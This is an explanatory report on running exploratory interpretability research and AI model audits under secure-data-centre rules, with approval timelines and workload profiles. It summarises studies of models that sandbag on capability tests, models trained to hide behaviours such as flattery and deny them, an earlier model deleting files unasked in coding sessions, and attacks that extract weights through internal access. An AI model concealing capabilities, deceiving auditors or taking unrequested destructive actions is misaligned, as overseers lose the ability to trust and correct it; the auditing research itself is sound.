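# Exploratory interpretability research under project approval and output review

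## Interpretability research and secure data centres: how each works

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, by reading or changing its internal states. A secure data centre, also called a trusted research environment, is a controlled facility where approved people analyse sensitive data that they cannot take away. Much of interpretability developed through work on models that researchers could run on their own machines, while secure data centres developed through work with health records and official statistics. Proposals for model audits combine the two. In a model audit, people other than an AI model's builders examine it to test claims about its behaviour or safety. Developers of the most capable models rarely share copies, so some proposals would have auditors examine the model inside a controlled facility, under rules much like those that protect patient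 records.

Much interpretability research is exploratory, meaning that the researcher chooses the next experiment after seeing the last result, often before forming a firm hypothesis. Secure data centres require a plan first, which is easier to provide for confirmatory work, where the researcher tests a hypothesis by a procedure fixed in advance.

### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers in between are called activations. Each layer produces a long list of them for every word or piece of a word, and these lists hold whatever the network has computed about the text so far. People can't interpret these lists just by reading them, so researchers use tools to analyze them.

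A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a given concept is present. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites activations as a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will match something a person can name.

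*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that probes find only correlations, so a probe can detect a concept in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To find out whether the model uses the concept, a researcher has to intervene on the activations. One standard way is to copy activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

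A real case shows how these steps fit together. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe investigating one such reply, in Russian, during Anthropic's pre-release audit. They read the model's activations with a tool that pairs two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English.

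References to Russian started earlier in the prompt than the word "vodka", and the reply still came in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne", so "vodka" probably didn't trigger the switch. They then looked at five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language. In every one, they found early signs of the coming language and almost no mentions of other foreign languages. Because the pattern was so consistent and the prompts often contained no plausible cue, the researchers began to suspect the training data. Some training examples might have paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

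Nobody could have planned this sequence on the first day, because searching the training data became an obvious step only after the earlier results had made a simple trigger word look unlikely.

The champagne test changed only the prompt, whereas steering changes the activations directly. Anthropic gives an example of steering in its 2026 system card (a developer's published safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of that model sometimes took destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely, which Anthropic calls "somewhat unexpected". Its tentative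 explanation is that the positive states push the model to act at once, while the negative ones push it to deliberate first and consider the risks. The researchers then checked transcripts without steering and found that positive-emotion activations were higher just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

AI systems can also run this cycle themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an agent that forms a hypothesis about what a component does, writes and runs code to intervene on the component, and revises the hypothesis if the result refutes it.

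Reading activations may not contribute much on its own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also use an activation-reading tool did no better than agents with the transcript alone. This held for three kinds of tool, including sparse autoencoders and the activation-to-words method from the Russian case. That method's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change behaviour. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately planted quirks, but this result suggests that readings mostly provide guesses. Karvonen and colleagues barred their agents from intervening because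 an agent that could intervene might run the experiment and see the answer. An access scheme that made reading easy but intervention slow would therefore delay the experiments that settle an audit's questions.

### What auditors want and what developers fear

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access to a model by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The paper defines white-box access as full access to activations and gradients (numbers that show how the output would shift if an internal value changed slightly), including the ability to view and alter the model's internal states. Many people use "white-box"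 more loosely, for any access to a model's internals, such as activations, gradients or weights, as well as its replies.

On the stricter scale, the champagne test needs only black-box access, reading the activations needs at least grey-box access, and steering needs white-box access. The last step in the Russian case required looking at the training data, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate kind of disclosure, with direct queries of the data at the highest level of access. Anthropic's researchers could move from one step to the next because they were investigating their own company's model. An outside auditor would have needed permission for each step, ideally in advance, before knowing which would matter.

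Testing with prompts alone covers very little of what a model might do, and tests on the model's internals can expose dangerous capabilities that prompt-and-reply testing misses. But access to activations and gradients also makes a model easier to reverse-engineer. Researchers have shown attacks that recover internal parameters, in some settings even the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

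*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also lists the exposure of trade secrets and security-critical information as a danger. Some of the research tools are sensitive too. Both halves of the activation-to-words tool start as copies of the model under study, so an auditor who took away either half would have something fairly close to the model itself.

Proposals for deeper access therefore tend to keep the model in a controlled environment. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, or evaluations on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues, who want access to be timely as well as deep and secure, propose secure evaluation environments and point to the "clean rooms" used in company mergers, which are isolated spaces for analysing confidential files. Secure data centres have used similar arrangements for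 years to deal with much the same problem, in which a researcher needs to work with sensitive material that its custodian cannot release.

### A project in a secure data centre

Custodians of health data used to approve a project and then send the researchers a trimmed copy of the records. *Trusted Research Environments* (Health Data Research UK [HDR UK], 2020) describes the move to a model where analysts work on the data remotely and the data stay where they are. Many British centres organise their rules around the Five Safes, which *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (Bennett Institute, 2023) traces to a data laboratory at the Office for National Statistics. Centres using the framework assess whether the project, people, data, setting and outputs are each safe. They consider the answers together, so tight control on one can make up for looser control on another.

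Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people over 60 who take a certain drug go into hospital with heart problems less often than others. This example comes from *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of people who operate such centres. The researcher first submits a proposal. Under HDR UK's list of requirements, it must state who will use the data, who is funding the work, its purpose, the methods of analysis, the period of access, and what will happen to the data at the end. She also has to name the software and code she wants to use inside the centre, which may review them before installing them. If the custodian accepts the proposal, she receives purpose-bound approval, which allows her to use the data only for the questions named in it.

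The centre also vets her. She proves her identity and training, declares her affiliations and any conflicts of interest, describes her record of handling sensitive data, and signs a binding agreement. Meanwhile, staff prepare the data, typically by replacing patient numbers with codes specific to her centre or project.

Then she can start. In an interactive session, she works on the secure system and sees each result at once, such as a table of 5,000 patients with their ages, medicines and hospital admissions. Under other arrangements, she submits code as a queued job and sees results only after it has run.

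Everything she produces must pass output review, a check for sensitive content, before it leaves the centre. She asks for particular files to be released, and staff at the centre go through them, sometimes with the owner of the data. All 22 operators in the study by Kavianpour and colleagues allowed tables and graphs of grouped data to leave, and required a minimum number of data points behind each figure so that no reader could pick out an individual. Once the files pass, the centre releases them and she can publish, while the patients' individual records stay in the centre.

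The same process would work for a model audit, with the model in place of the records, but checking outputs and deciding who checks them would both be harder. A reviewer can count the patients behind a cell in a table, but has no equally simple test for whether a set of activations reveals a trade secret. Kavianpour and colleagues heard a similar complaint from operators who had to check AI models trained on patient data, since someone can hide records in the weights. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to prevent the audited company from observing or influencing the tests, but a developer that reviewed every output itself, as owners of health data sometimes do, would see much of what the auditor was testing.

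### Where the work can wait

A project can stall at three stages. It may wait for approval before any experiment has run, and possibly again later if the researcher needs data or software that the proposal left out. Its jobs may then wait in a queue behind other people's work, and finished results may wait for review.

Approval and queues affect every researcher, but how much output review slows the work depends almost entirely on where the researcher can see results. A researcher who sees results inside the boundary waits for review only when something must leave, while one who sees only released results waits after every experiment. If an investigation takes ten experiments, each designed based on the previous one, and only the conclusion has to leave, the researcher inside goes through one review and the researcher outside goes through ten.

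In the Russian case, an auditor with an interactive session could have read the descriptions of the activations, swapped the word, compared the five transcripts and searched the training data before requesting any release. Only the short written finding at the end would have needed review. An auditor limited to released results would have had to wait for a reviewer to clear the first descriptions before learning that they mentioned Russian. Because those descriptions are free text about the internals of an unreleased model, a cautious reviewer would be unlikely to approve them without close scrutiny.

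Both arrangements can be called secure access, and both can satisfy the Five Safes. An auditor working inside the secure environment still has to wait for review before sharing anything outside it, whether to get the opinion of a colleague without approval or to show a regulator an intermediate result.

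## How many experiments an audit needs, and which must wait for earlier results

How long an auditor outside the boundary waits depends on how many of her experiments build on earlier ones. Some audits involve many tests that could all be listed on the first morning. In others, such as the Russian case, the tests needed become clear only as results come in. An auditor can estimate which kind of audit she has before choosing where to do it.

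### Profiling the work

A workload profile needs three counts: the number of experiments the audit will take, the length of its longest chain of dependent experiments, and the number of results that have to leave the secure environment. An experiment is dependent if nobody can design it until they know the previous result.

The Russian case took eight experiments: the first reading of the activations, the "champagne" test, one for each of the five transcripts, and the search of the training data. The researchers could read the transcripts in any order, or all at once, so the longest chain of experiments that had to wait for earlier results has only four steps. Only the written finding had to be released.

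The total number of experiments determines the computing bill, but the wait depends on how many must be run in sequence. An auditor who sees only released results could submit the five transcripts as one job for a reviewer to check together, which would reduce the rounds of review from eight to four.

An auditor can find the dependent steps by asking whether the code for each planned experiment could be written today. Some steps only look dependent. Anthropic's researchers tried "champagne" after reading the activations, but an auditor could replace every noun in the prompt in a single batch without reading the activations first. This wastes some runs but reduces the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The search of the training data still had to wait for earlier results.

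The number of experiments in exploratory work can only be given as a range, and similar past investigations are the best guide. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies and has an agent edit the prompt to explain each case. The agent runs 5 to 15 experiments per case, at a cost of roughly $1 to $2. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function while explaining a short animation script. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

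Most people would test "upper" and "lower" only after the first renaming had worked, so this chain probably has at least two steps. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how many of the 5 to 15 experiments waited for an earlier one. For planning, the chain could be as short as one step, if someone lists every edit in advance, or as long as fifteen. The 30 replies to each edit don't lengthen the chain, since the model can produce them all at once.

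Marking which results must leave is easier. Fifteen edits with 30 replies each would produce 450 replies, but an outside reader needs only the explanation, the edits that support it, and how often the mistake occurred under each. The rest can stay inside unless someone outside wants to check the count.

### How researchers describe exploration

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how long chains of experiments arise. After choosing a problem, a researcher goes through three stages, which he calls exploration, understanding and distillation.

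During exploration the researcher often doesn't know what to ask. A project may begin with a question as broad as "what changes in a language model when its developer trains it to chat?" The aim at this stage is to gain information, so Nanda advises running many experiments, plotting the data in different ways and checking often whether the researcher is learning quickly enough. He calls fast feedback loops and flexible tools "absolutely crucial" for this work.

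The understanding stage begins once the researcher has a hypothesis that evidence could refute, such as Nanda's example that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. In the distillation stage, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and supports them well enough to persuade a sceptical outsider, using sanity checks, strong baselines and tests of other explanations.

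Exploration produces long chains of experiments that each depend on the one before, and little output that needs to be released. In distillation, a researcher can list most of the checks beforehand and run them as a batch, and this is also when results have to be released. Understanding falls between the two. Nanda says that researchers often return to exploration when an experiment turns out to make no sense or a result looks strange, and that they may also have to return during distillation. An auditor who books two weeks of interactive access followed by a month of queued jobs should therefore expect to need interactive access again.

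Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote this, and he warns that it is "massively flavoured by my own subjective experience" and may not hold for others. He doesn't measure how much worse exploration gets when feedback slows down, which would require experiments that vary the delay.

His team later put limits on exploration. In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now tied its work to proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run today to track progress towards a more distant goal. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a specially trained test model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written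 reasoning, and build something more complex only if those fail.

Curiosity-driven work still has a place, but with a time limit. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team aims for an "aggressive two weeks" and then looks for an objective task to check whether it has found anything true and useful.

The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The researchers spent the first half of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda says he learned little from it. They learned more once they tried to use them. Sparse autoencoders helped generate hypotheses when the team had no idea what was going on in a model, but simple probes and steering vectors worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

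A proxy task suits a secure data centre because an auditor can specify it in a proposal and run it as a batch at the end. The time limit caps exploration at two weeks, but that schedule only works if results come back quickly. If each result took two days to clear review, an auditor could complete only a handful of rounds in that time.

An audit already has a deadline and a claim to test, so one reader's objection to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* applies less to it. The reader argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. That may be right about science in general. The revision is also testimony, because it rests on the team's own judgement of which of its projects it learned most from.

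### What runs out in a timed audit

Auditing games come closer to a measurement. One team prepares models with known problems, and a second team has to find those problems without being told what they are. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for instance by performing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. The auditors received two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones, and had to say which models sandbagged and on which tests.

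Each side had three or four people, although the paper credits five auditors in the final game. The auditors had 40 person-hours for a trial game, 160 for the first phase of the final game and 80 for the second. For a team of four, 160 person-hours is one working week. These figures count only time after the models arrived, so they exclude the time the auditors had already spent developing and checking their methods.

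In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, but cleared the other and flagged all three harmless models. In the second phase, they could also train the models. Their best method was to train a model on a single worked example of a task and see whether its score jumped, which would suggest that it had been holding back. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one harmless model, but they also stopped suspecting the sandbagger they had caught before, so they finished with two of five correct.

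Taylor and colleagues write that auditors "can only try so many methods or hyperparameters under timed conditions". (Hyperparameters are a method's settings.) The range of techniques made it hard to explore any one in depth, and the work was difficult to divide. The auditors never tried sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long.

The experiments the auditors didn't run are the most useful part of the audit for planning. They ran out of time to train any model on worked examples of two of the five tasks, and they did no training on one of the harmless models. Later analysis suggests that these runs would probably have cleared that model and exposed the second sandbagger, for a total of four correct verdicts out of five.

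Very little of this missing work depended on earlier results. The auditors had already settled on the method and only had to repeat it across the remaining models and tasks. The game included 21 combinations of model and task. Someone still had to write the training code for tasks in which the models use software tools, but after that a queue could have run the jobs overnight. The same was true of prompting, which depended little on earlier results. Among other techniques, the auditors used sixteen special system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Trying each on all 21 combinations would take 336 runs before any repeats, and the auditors struggled to run enough repeats to be confident in the differences they saw.

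In other parts of the game, a person did need to look at one result before choosing the next step. During the first phase, the auditors' probes for deception correctly gave one sandbagger high scores on many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. They had tested the probes by telling each model to underperform and checking whether its deception scores rose. The other sandbagger's scores didn't rise, so the auditors set that probe aside. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards that a closer look at which words produced high scores could have given the auditors more confidence. Someone doing that looks at a few examples, forms a suspicion and uses it to pick the next few.

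The organisers also changed the rules to allow training after seeing how the first phase had gone. In a secure data centre, that would have introduced a new method in the middle of the audit, which might have needed a new approval.

The auditors were short of time even though they had the models' weights and faced no job queue or output review, which are better conditions than most outside auditors can expect. Taylor and colleagues say that one team's work on ten models, including the trial, can't establish a success rate for audits in general.

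### Whether audits need rapid work on a model's internals

Developers are reluctant to give access to their models' internals, so it matters whether an auditor needs repeated experiments on them or only one round of readings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was additionally trained not to admit to it.

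Sheshadri and colleagues examined each model with an investigator agent, an AI system that runs audit experiments on another model and decides which experiment to run next. The agent could write up to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting what its tools returned. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. They ran it 16 times per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

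With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box tools each raised this rate, to 58.0% by having the audited model continue a piece of raw text, to 53.2% by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and to 51.6% by writing the opening words of its reply for it. With each tool, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, optionally guided by a hint from the agent, and the audited model answers them in parallel. When the agent used the same techniques without these bulk prompts, it did no better than with chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%.

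White-box tools helped the agent less than the bulk tools did, even on the models where they worked best. On those models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models given the more effective kind of training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

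This is only weak evidence against the idea that audits need rapid white-box iteration, because the agent had little chance to iterate with most of these tools. Three of the five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, a model that describes activations in words, and the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. All three gave the agent readings from the same 50 general prompts, so it could not pick a prompt, look at the activations and then pick another. Only steering let the agent use its own messages, and Sheshadri and colleagues had worked out the steering directions in advance. AuditBench therefore mostly compares bulk prompting with a single batch of readings.

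That single batch was sometimes enough to start an investigation. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. In one version of this test, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with the tool that describes activations in words. The autoencoder's features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model showed the bias. Two of the bulk prompting tools did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

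An audit like this would suit a secure data centre fairly well. The white-box part is one queued job on 50 prompts. The steps that depend on earlier results are ordinary questions to the model, which need quick answers but no access to its internals.

A better investigator might have learned more from the internals. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model since overtaken by much stronger ones, and it often didn't use tools that would have helped. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. In their summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues say that agents often tried a productive tool only 5 to 10 times before going back to chat. They suggest that the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent learns from it may narrow as agents improve.

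White-box tools had a larger role in an earlier test. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), from Anthropic, describes an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. The agent played an auditing game that Anthropic had previously given to four human teams. Three of them found the model's hidden objective, and the team that failed had no access to the weights or training data. For the agent, the interpretability tools and the data search were "key to winning". In one run, the model's internals suggested that it recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with it.

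That agent won 13% of the time on its own and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. This is encouraging for an auditor facing long waits, because parallel copies add experiments without making any one chain of experiments much longer. But the result comes from one model, and Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

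It is uncertain how much of this applies to real models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the method used to train a planted behaviour into a model changed how well interpretability tools could recover it. In a set of 19 such models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. Damage from training might therefore make some white-box tools look worse than they are. Tools could also look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a model's internals, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

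It is therefore still unclear whether auditors need rapid white-box iteration. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour can reasonably batch the activation readings and save interactive time for prompting. Batching stops working when the claim under audit is about what happens inside the model, because the auditor then has to intervene on the internals, and where she intervenes next may well depend on what the last intervention did.

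### Audits that can run as one batch

Some audits hardly depend on earlier results. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried every combination on a grid of three resources: depth of access, number of queries and size of the auditor's probe. One of their three tasks was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

The researchers took transcripts from an existing collection that labels each reply as honest or a lie, and replayed them through four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. From each replay they extracted the probabilities the model gave to the words and its activations at several depths. They trained probes on these numbers, using 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model, and tested them on statements not used in training. They repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

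Goyal and colleagues score a probe by how well it separates lies from honest replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data helped, but not enough to replace access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98.

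Once somebody has designed a study like this, it can go into a queue. The study processes thousands of transcripts in a single step, so a one-day wait delays the auditor by about a day however many transcripts there are. The auditor also needs to export very little data. In this design each reply becomes 256 numbers per layer, so 3,000 transcripts produce 768,000 numbers for one layer, but the finding is a small table of scores.

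Another task measured how far a simple classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Here too, extra queries helped more than access to the classifier's internals, and an auditor can write the queries on the first day.

A fixed design works only for the problem its designers had in mind. All the lies in the training set came from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score of probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one of these kinds, in which models changed their answers under situational pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more of the original lies often made results on new kinds slightly worse. An auditor who got such a score back from the queue would have to do exploratory work again to find out why.

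Goyal and colleagues mention that a later study could add the freedom to choose queries adaptively and the length of the audit to the grid as resources. They measured neither, so an auditor can't learn from their results how much she would lose by fixing every query in advance.

Audit tasks vary in how much they depend on earlier results, from fixed measurements, which depend on them least, to open-ended searches for a cause. The ratings below are judgements based on each study's setup, because none of the studies counted how many experiments had to wait for another.

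| Audit task | Dependence on earlier results | Size in the studies | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a gap between two groups | Low | 4 to 100 queries per estimate (Goyal and colleagues) | One number per model |
| Score replies with a lie-detection probe | Low once designed | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model (Goyal and colleagues) | A table of scores |
| Repeat a chosen sandbagging test on every model and task | Low once the code exists | 21 combinations (Taylor and colleagues) | The change in score for each combination |
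| Read activations on a fixed set of prompts | Low for the readings, higher for the follow-up | 50 prompts (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Only readings that become evidence |
| Send prompts in bulk to look for odd behaviour | Medium, if each batch uses a hint from the last | 20 or 100 prompts per batch (Sheshadri and colleagues) | A few example replies |
| Check that a probe detects what it should | Medium | No count available | A short summary of the checks |
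| Explain one odd behaviour by editing the prompt | Medium to high | 5 to 15 experiments (Karvonen and colleagues) | The explanation, the key edits and their effects |
| Trace an unexplained behaviour to its cause | High | 8 experiments in a chain of 4, in the Russian case | A written finding |

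## Getting a project approved when the questions are not yet known

Secure data centres decide whether to grant researchers access based on the work they propose. An auditor who wants to trace an odd behaviour to its cause can describe the behaviour and her first few experiments, but not the later ones, because they depend on earlier results. The longer the chain of experiments, the smaller the share she can describe in a proposal.

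The US system is a good one to examine step by step because the government publishes its approval rules and waiting times. Its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) are secure rooms, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks, where outside researchers analyse confidential records from the Census Bureau and other agencies. Since December 2022, researchers have applied through a shared online form called the Standard Application Process, which covers 16 statistical agencies and units.

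### From proposal to first session

Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), researchers start well before they submit a proposal. They first contact the administrator of their local centre, who will probably ask for two or three pages on the questions, datasets, methods and planned output. The Bureau then expects several drafts, and the centre's director should agree to host the project before the team submits the proposal.

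The application form described in NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) requires 3 to 10 pages on methods, 2 to 15 pages on the output applicants hope to take away, and an abstract that covers "the hypotheses to be tested". The abstract is the hard part for exploratory work, because a question as broad as Nanda's example about chat training contains no hypothesis.

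The Census Bureau's guidelines are looser than the form. Researchers write out the general equations they will estimate, but they don't have to list every variable or every version of the analysis. Reviewers accept that a research team is unlikely to know all the details in advance, and want enough detail to judge whether the project can succeed without undue risk. The guidelines include a sample timeline for a five-year, four-paper project on trade flows. The third paper's analysis, in year four, depends on feedback from the first paper's models after peer review. So a proposal can include a step that depends on earlier work, as long as the applicants can name that step at the start. The applicants in the sample already knew that their third paper would be about the geography of imports.

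Reviewers judge each proposal against the seven criteria in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*. For each criterion, the right-hand column of this table gives an inference about the closest question for a model audit.

| Criterion | What the Census Bureau requires | Closest question for a model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical purpose | No commercial, regulatory or enforcement use | None, since many audits would serve regulators |
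| Allowed use | The law and the agreements behind the data permit the project | Do the developer's contracts and the terms of access permit it? |
| Benefit to the programme | At least one of thirteen benefits to the Bureau's own work | None, unless audits have to help the developer |
| Limits on disclosure | Approved methods can hide the identity of people and firms | Can results leave without exposing weights or trade secrets? |
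| Demonstrated need | Public data cannot answer the question | Could prompts alone answer it? |
| Feasibility | The methods, time, skills and facilities are adequate | The same, with computing power as a likely bottleneck |
| Public trust | The project does not damage confidence in the Bureau | Whose trust counts, the public's or the developer's customers'? |

The last criterion, given in full in *Criteria for the Review and Disposition of Applications*, allows an agency to refuse a project that may put at risk the agency's ability to carry out its mission or collect data. Statistical agencies have reason to want this power because they depend on people and firms answering their surveys. But a developer with the same power could refuse any audit likely to embarrass it, so someone other than the developer should apply this criterion.

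After a project is approved, every researcher who will see the data still needs Special Sworn Status before getting access. This involves fingerprints, a background check, an interview and a lifelong oath of confidentiality with legal penalties. The Census Bureau accepts the paperwork only after it has approved the project, because the approved project shows that the person needs the status. Researchers also sign confidentiality or data use agreements, and some agencies require training or a security plan. At the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which has its own research data centres, researchers must finish the paperwork, pay, and wait for their dataset before they can book a visit.

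### How long approval takes

The Census Bureau takes at most 12 weeks to decide, although other owners of the data may add their own reviews. Under the shared process, the limit is 12 weeks for an application to one agency and 24 weeks for an application to several. There is no limit if someone outside the process, such as a state government, also has to agree.

NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives actual average review times for December 2022 to December 2025 of 75 days for one agency, 115 days for several, and 196 days where an outsider had to approve. In 2025 alone, the averages were 53 days for one agency and 129 for several. These figures exclude applications that researchers withdrew or abandoned. The time applicants spend revising their proposals does not count toward the official limits.

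At NCHS, review usually takes about 8 to 12 weeks, according to NCHS's *Application Review and Committee Decision*.

Vetting generally takes longer than the review. As of June 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau advises researchers to plan for at least three to four months before they can start work in the lab. If a team's review took one agency's 2025 average, the team would wait about five to six months after submitting the form, not counting the time it spent on drafts.

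Much of that wait comes from doing the steps one after another. Vetting can overlap with another agency's review but not with the Census Bureau's own review, according to the University of Utah's *Future RDC Researcher FAQ*. The project described in *Foreign Born Scientists and Engineers in the Workforce*, from America's DataHub, had to apply as an outside project even though its team included Census staff. Its new researchers could not begin vetting until the Bureau approved the project, and changes to the application caused more delay.

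The background check happens only once, so people who already have the status skip the longest step. Whoever runs model audits could vet a pool of auditors before they have projects. That would save months without loosening the rules on what an approved project may do.

Averages also don't reflect the risk that a custodian stops granting access altogether. In 2025, four US agencies paused or postponed applications or withdrew data, mostly because they lacked staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to most of its restricted datasets and cancelled nearly all the projects that used them, including ones under way. Projects that the tax service's statistics division had approved in 2024 stayed on hold because of a hiring freeze. An auditor with a deadline therefore needs the custodian to commit staff time as well as approve the project.

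British researchers are more pessimistic about their own system. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reports that many believe access takes more than 12 months. This figure is a perception rather than a measurement, and respondents often didn't understand the whole process or how long each part should take. Welpton advises the centres to publish the times.

*Understanding the challenges researchers face in accessing sensitive data* (van Hemert, Kavoussanakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a British team's own study, which needed data from two national centres, one run by Public Health Scotland and the other by the Office for National Statistics. The centres had different requirements, accredited researchers separately and gave their approvals one after the other. The most notable cause of the study's many delays was agreeing on a plan to link the data. The plan had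 to serve the study's purpose, satisfy the people at both centres who decide on access, and be technically possible. A model audit could meet the same problem if it needed a model from one company and usage records from another.

### What access is worth, and what delay costs

It would help to know how much research these months of waiting prevent, but the best evidence on the FSRDCs measures the value of access instead.

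*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) covers 10,060 empirical economists over a period when the network of centres providing access to confidential data grew to 31. It compares researchers whose institution gained a centre with similar researchers whose institution had none. A local centre raised use of the confidential data by 116% to 118% of the sample average, and researchers there published about 18% more papers in top journals. Some of the gain went to economists who never used the data but cited papers based on it or had colleagues who used it.

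Universities with rising research output might have been more likely to win centres, which would exaggerate the effect. Nagaraj and Tranchero argue that chance strongly influenced when and where centres opened. Universities often became interested in a centre after a change of leadership, and the National Science Foundation wanted centres spread across the country. Stanford didn't get one until 2010 because Berkeley, which is nearby, already had one.

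Researchers with a new centre nearby still had to write a proposal, pass vetting and submit their results for review. The centre only saved them a journey, though one administrator said that an hour's commute is enough to stop someone from ever applying. The study shows that access is valuable even with the delays, but not how much more economists would have produced with faster approval. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) acknowledge in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that the earlier result doesn't show whether the current rules support academic progress or stifle it.

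Their comparison covers only finished papers. Papers based on confidential Census data were 50% more likely to appear in one of the top five economics journals than other papers by the same author. The comparison leaves out projects abandoned while awaiting approval and questions that nobody proposed because the answer would have come too late. About 59% of the Census-data papers had an author who had already published in a top-five journal, against 38% of other papers, which may mean that the process favours people who are able to wait.

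To measure how much delay harms research, someone would have to compare similar projects that waited different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their quality. The agency pauses of 2025 might provide such a comparison, since staff shortages held up good and bad proposals alike.

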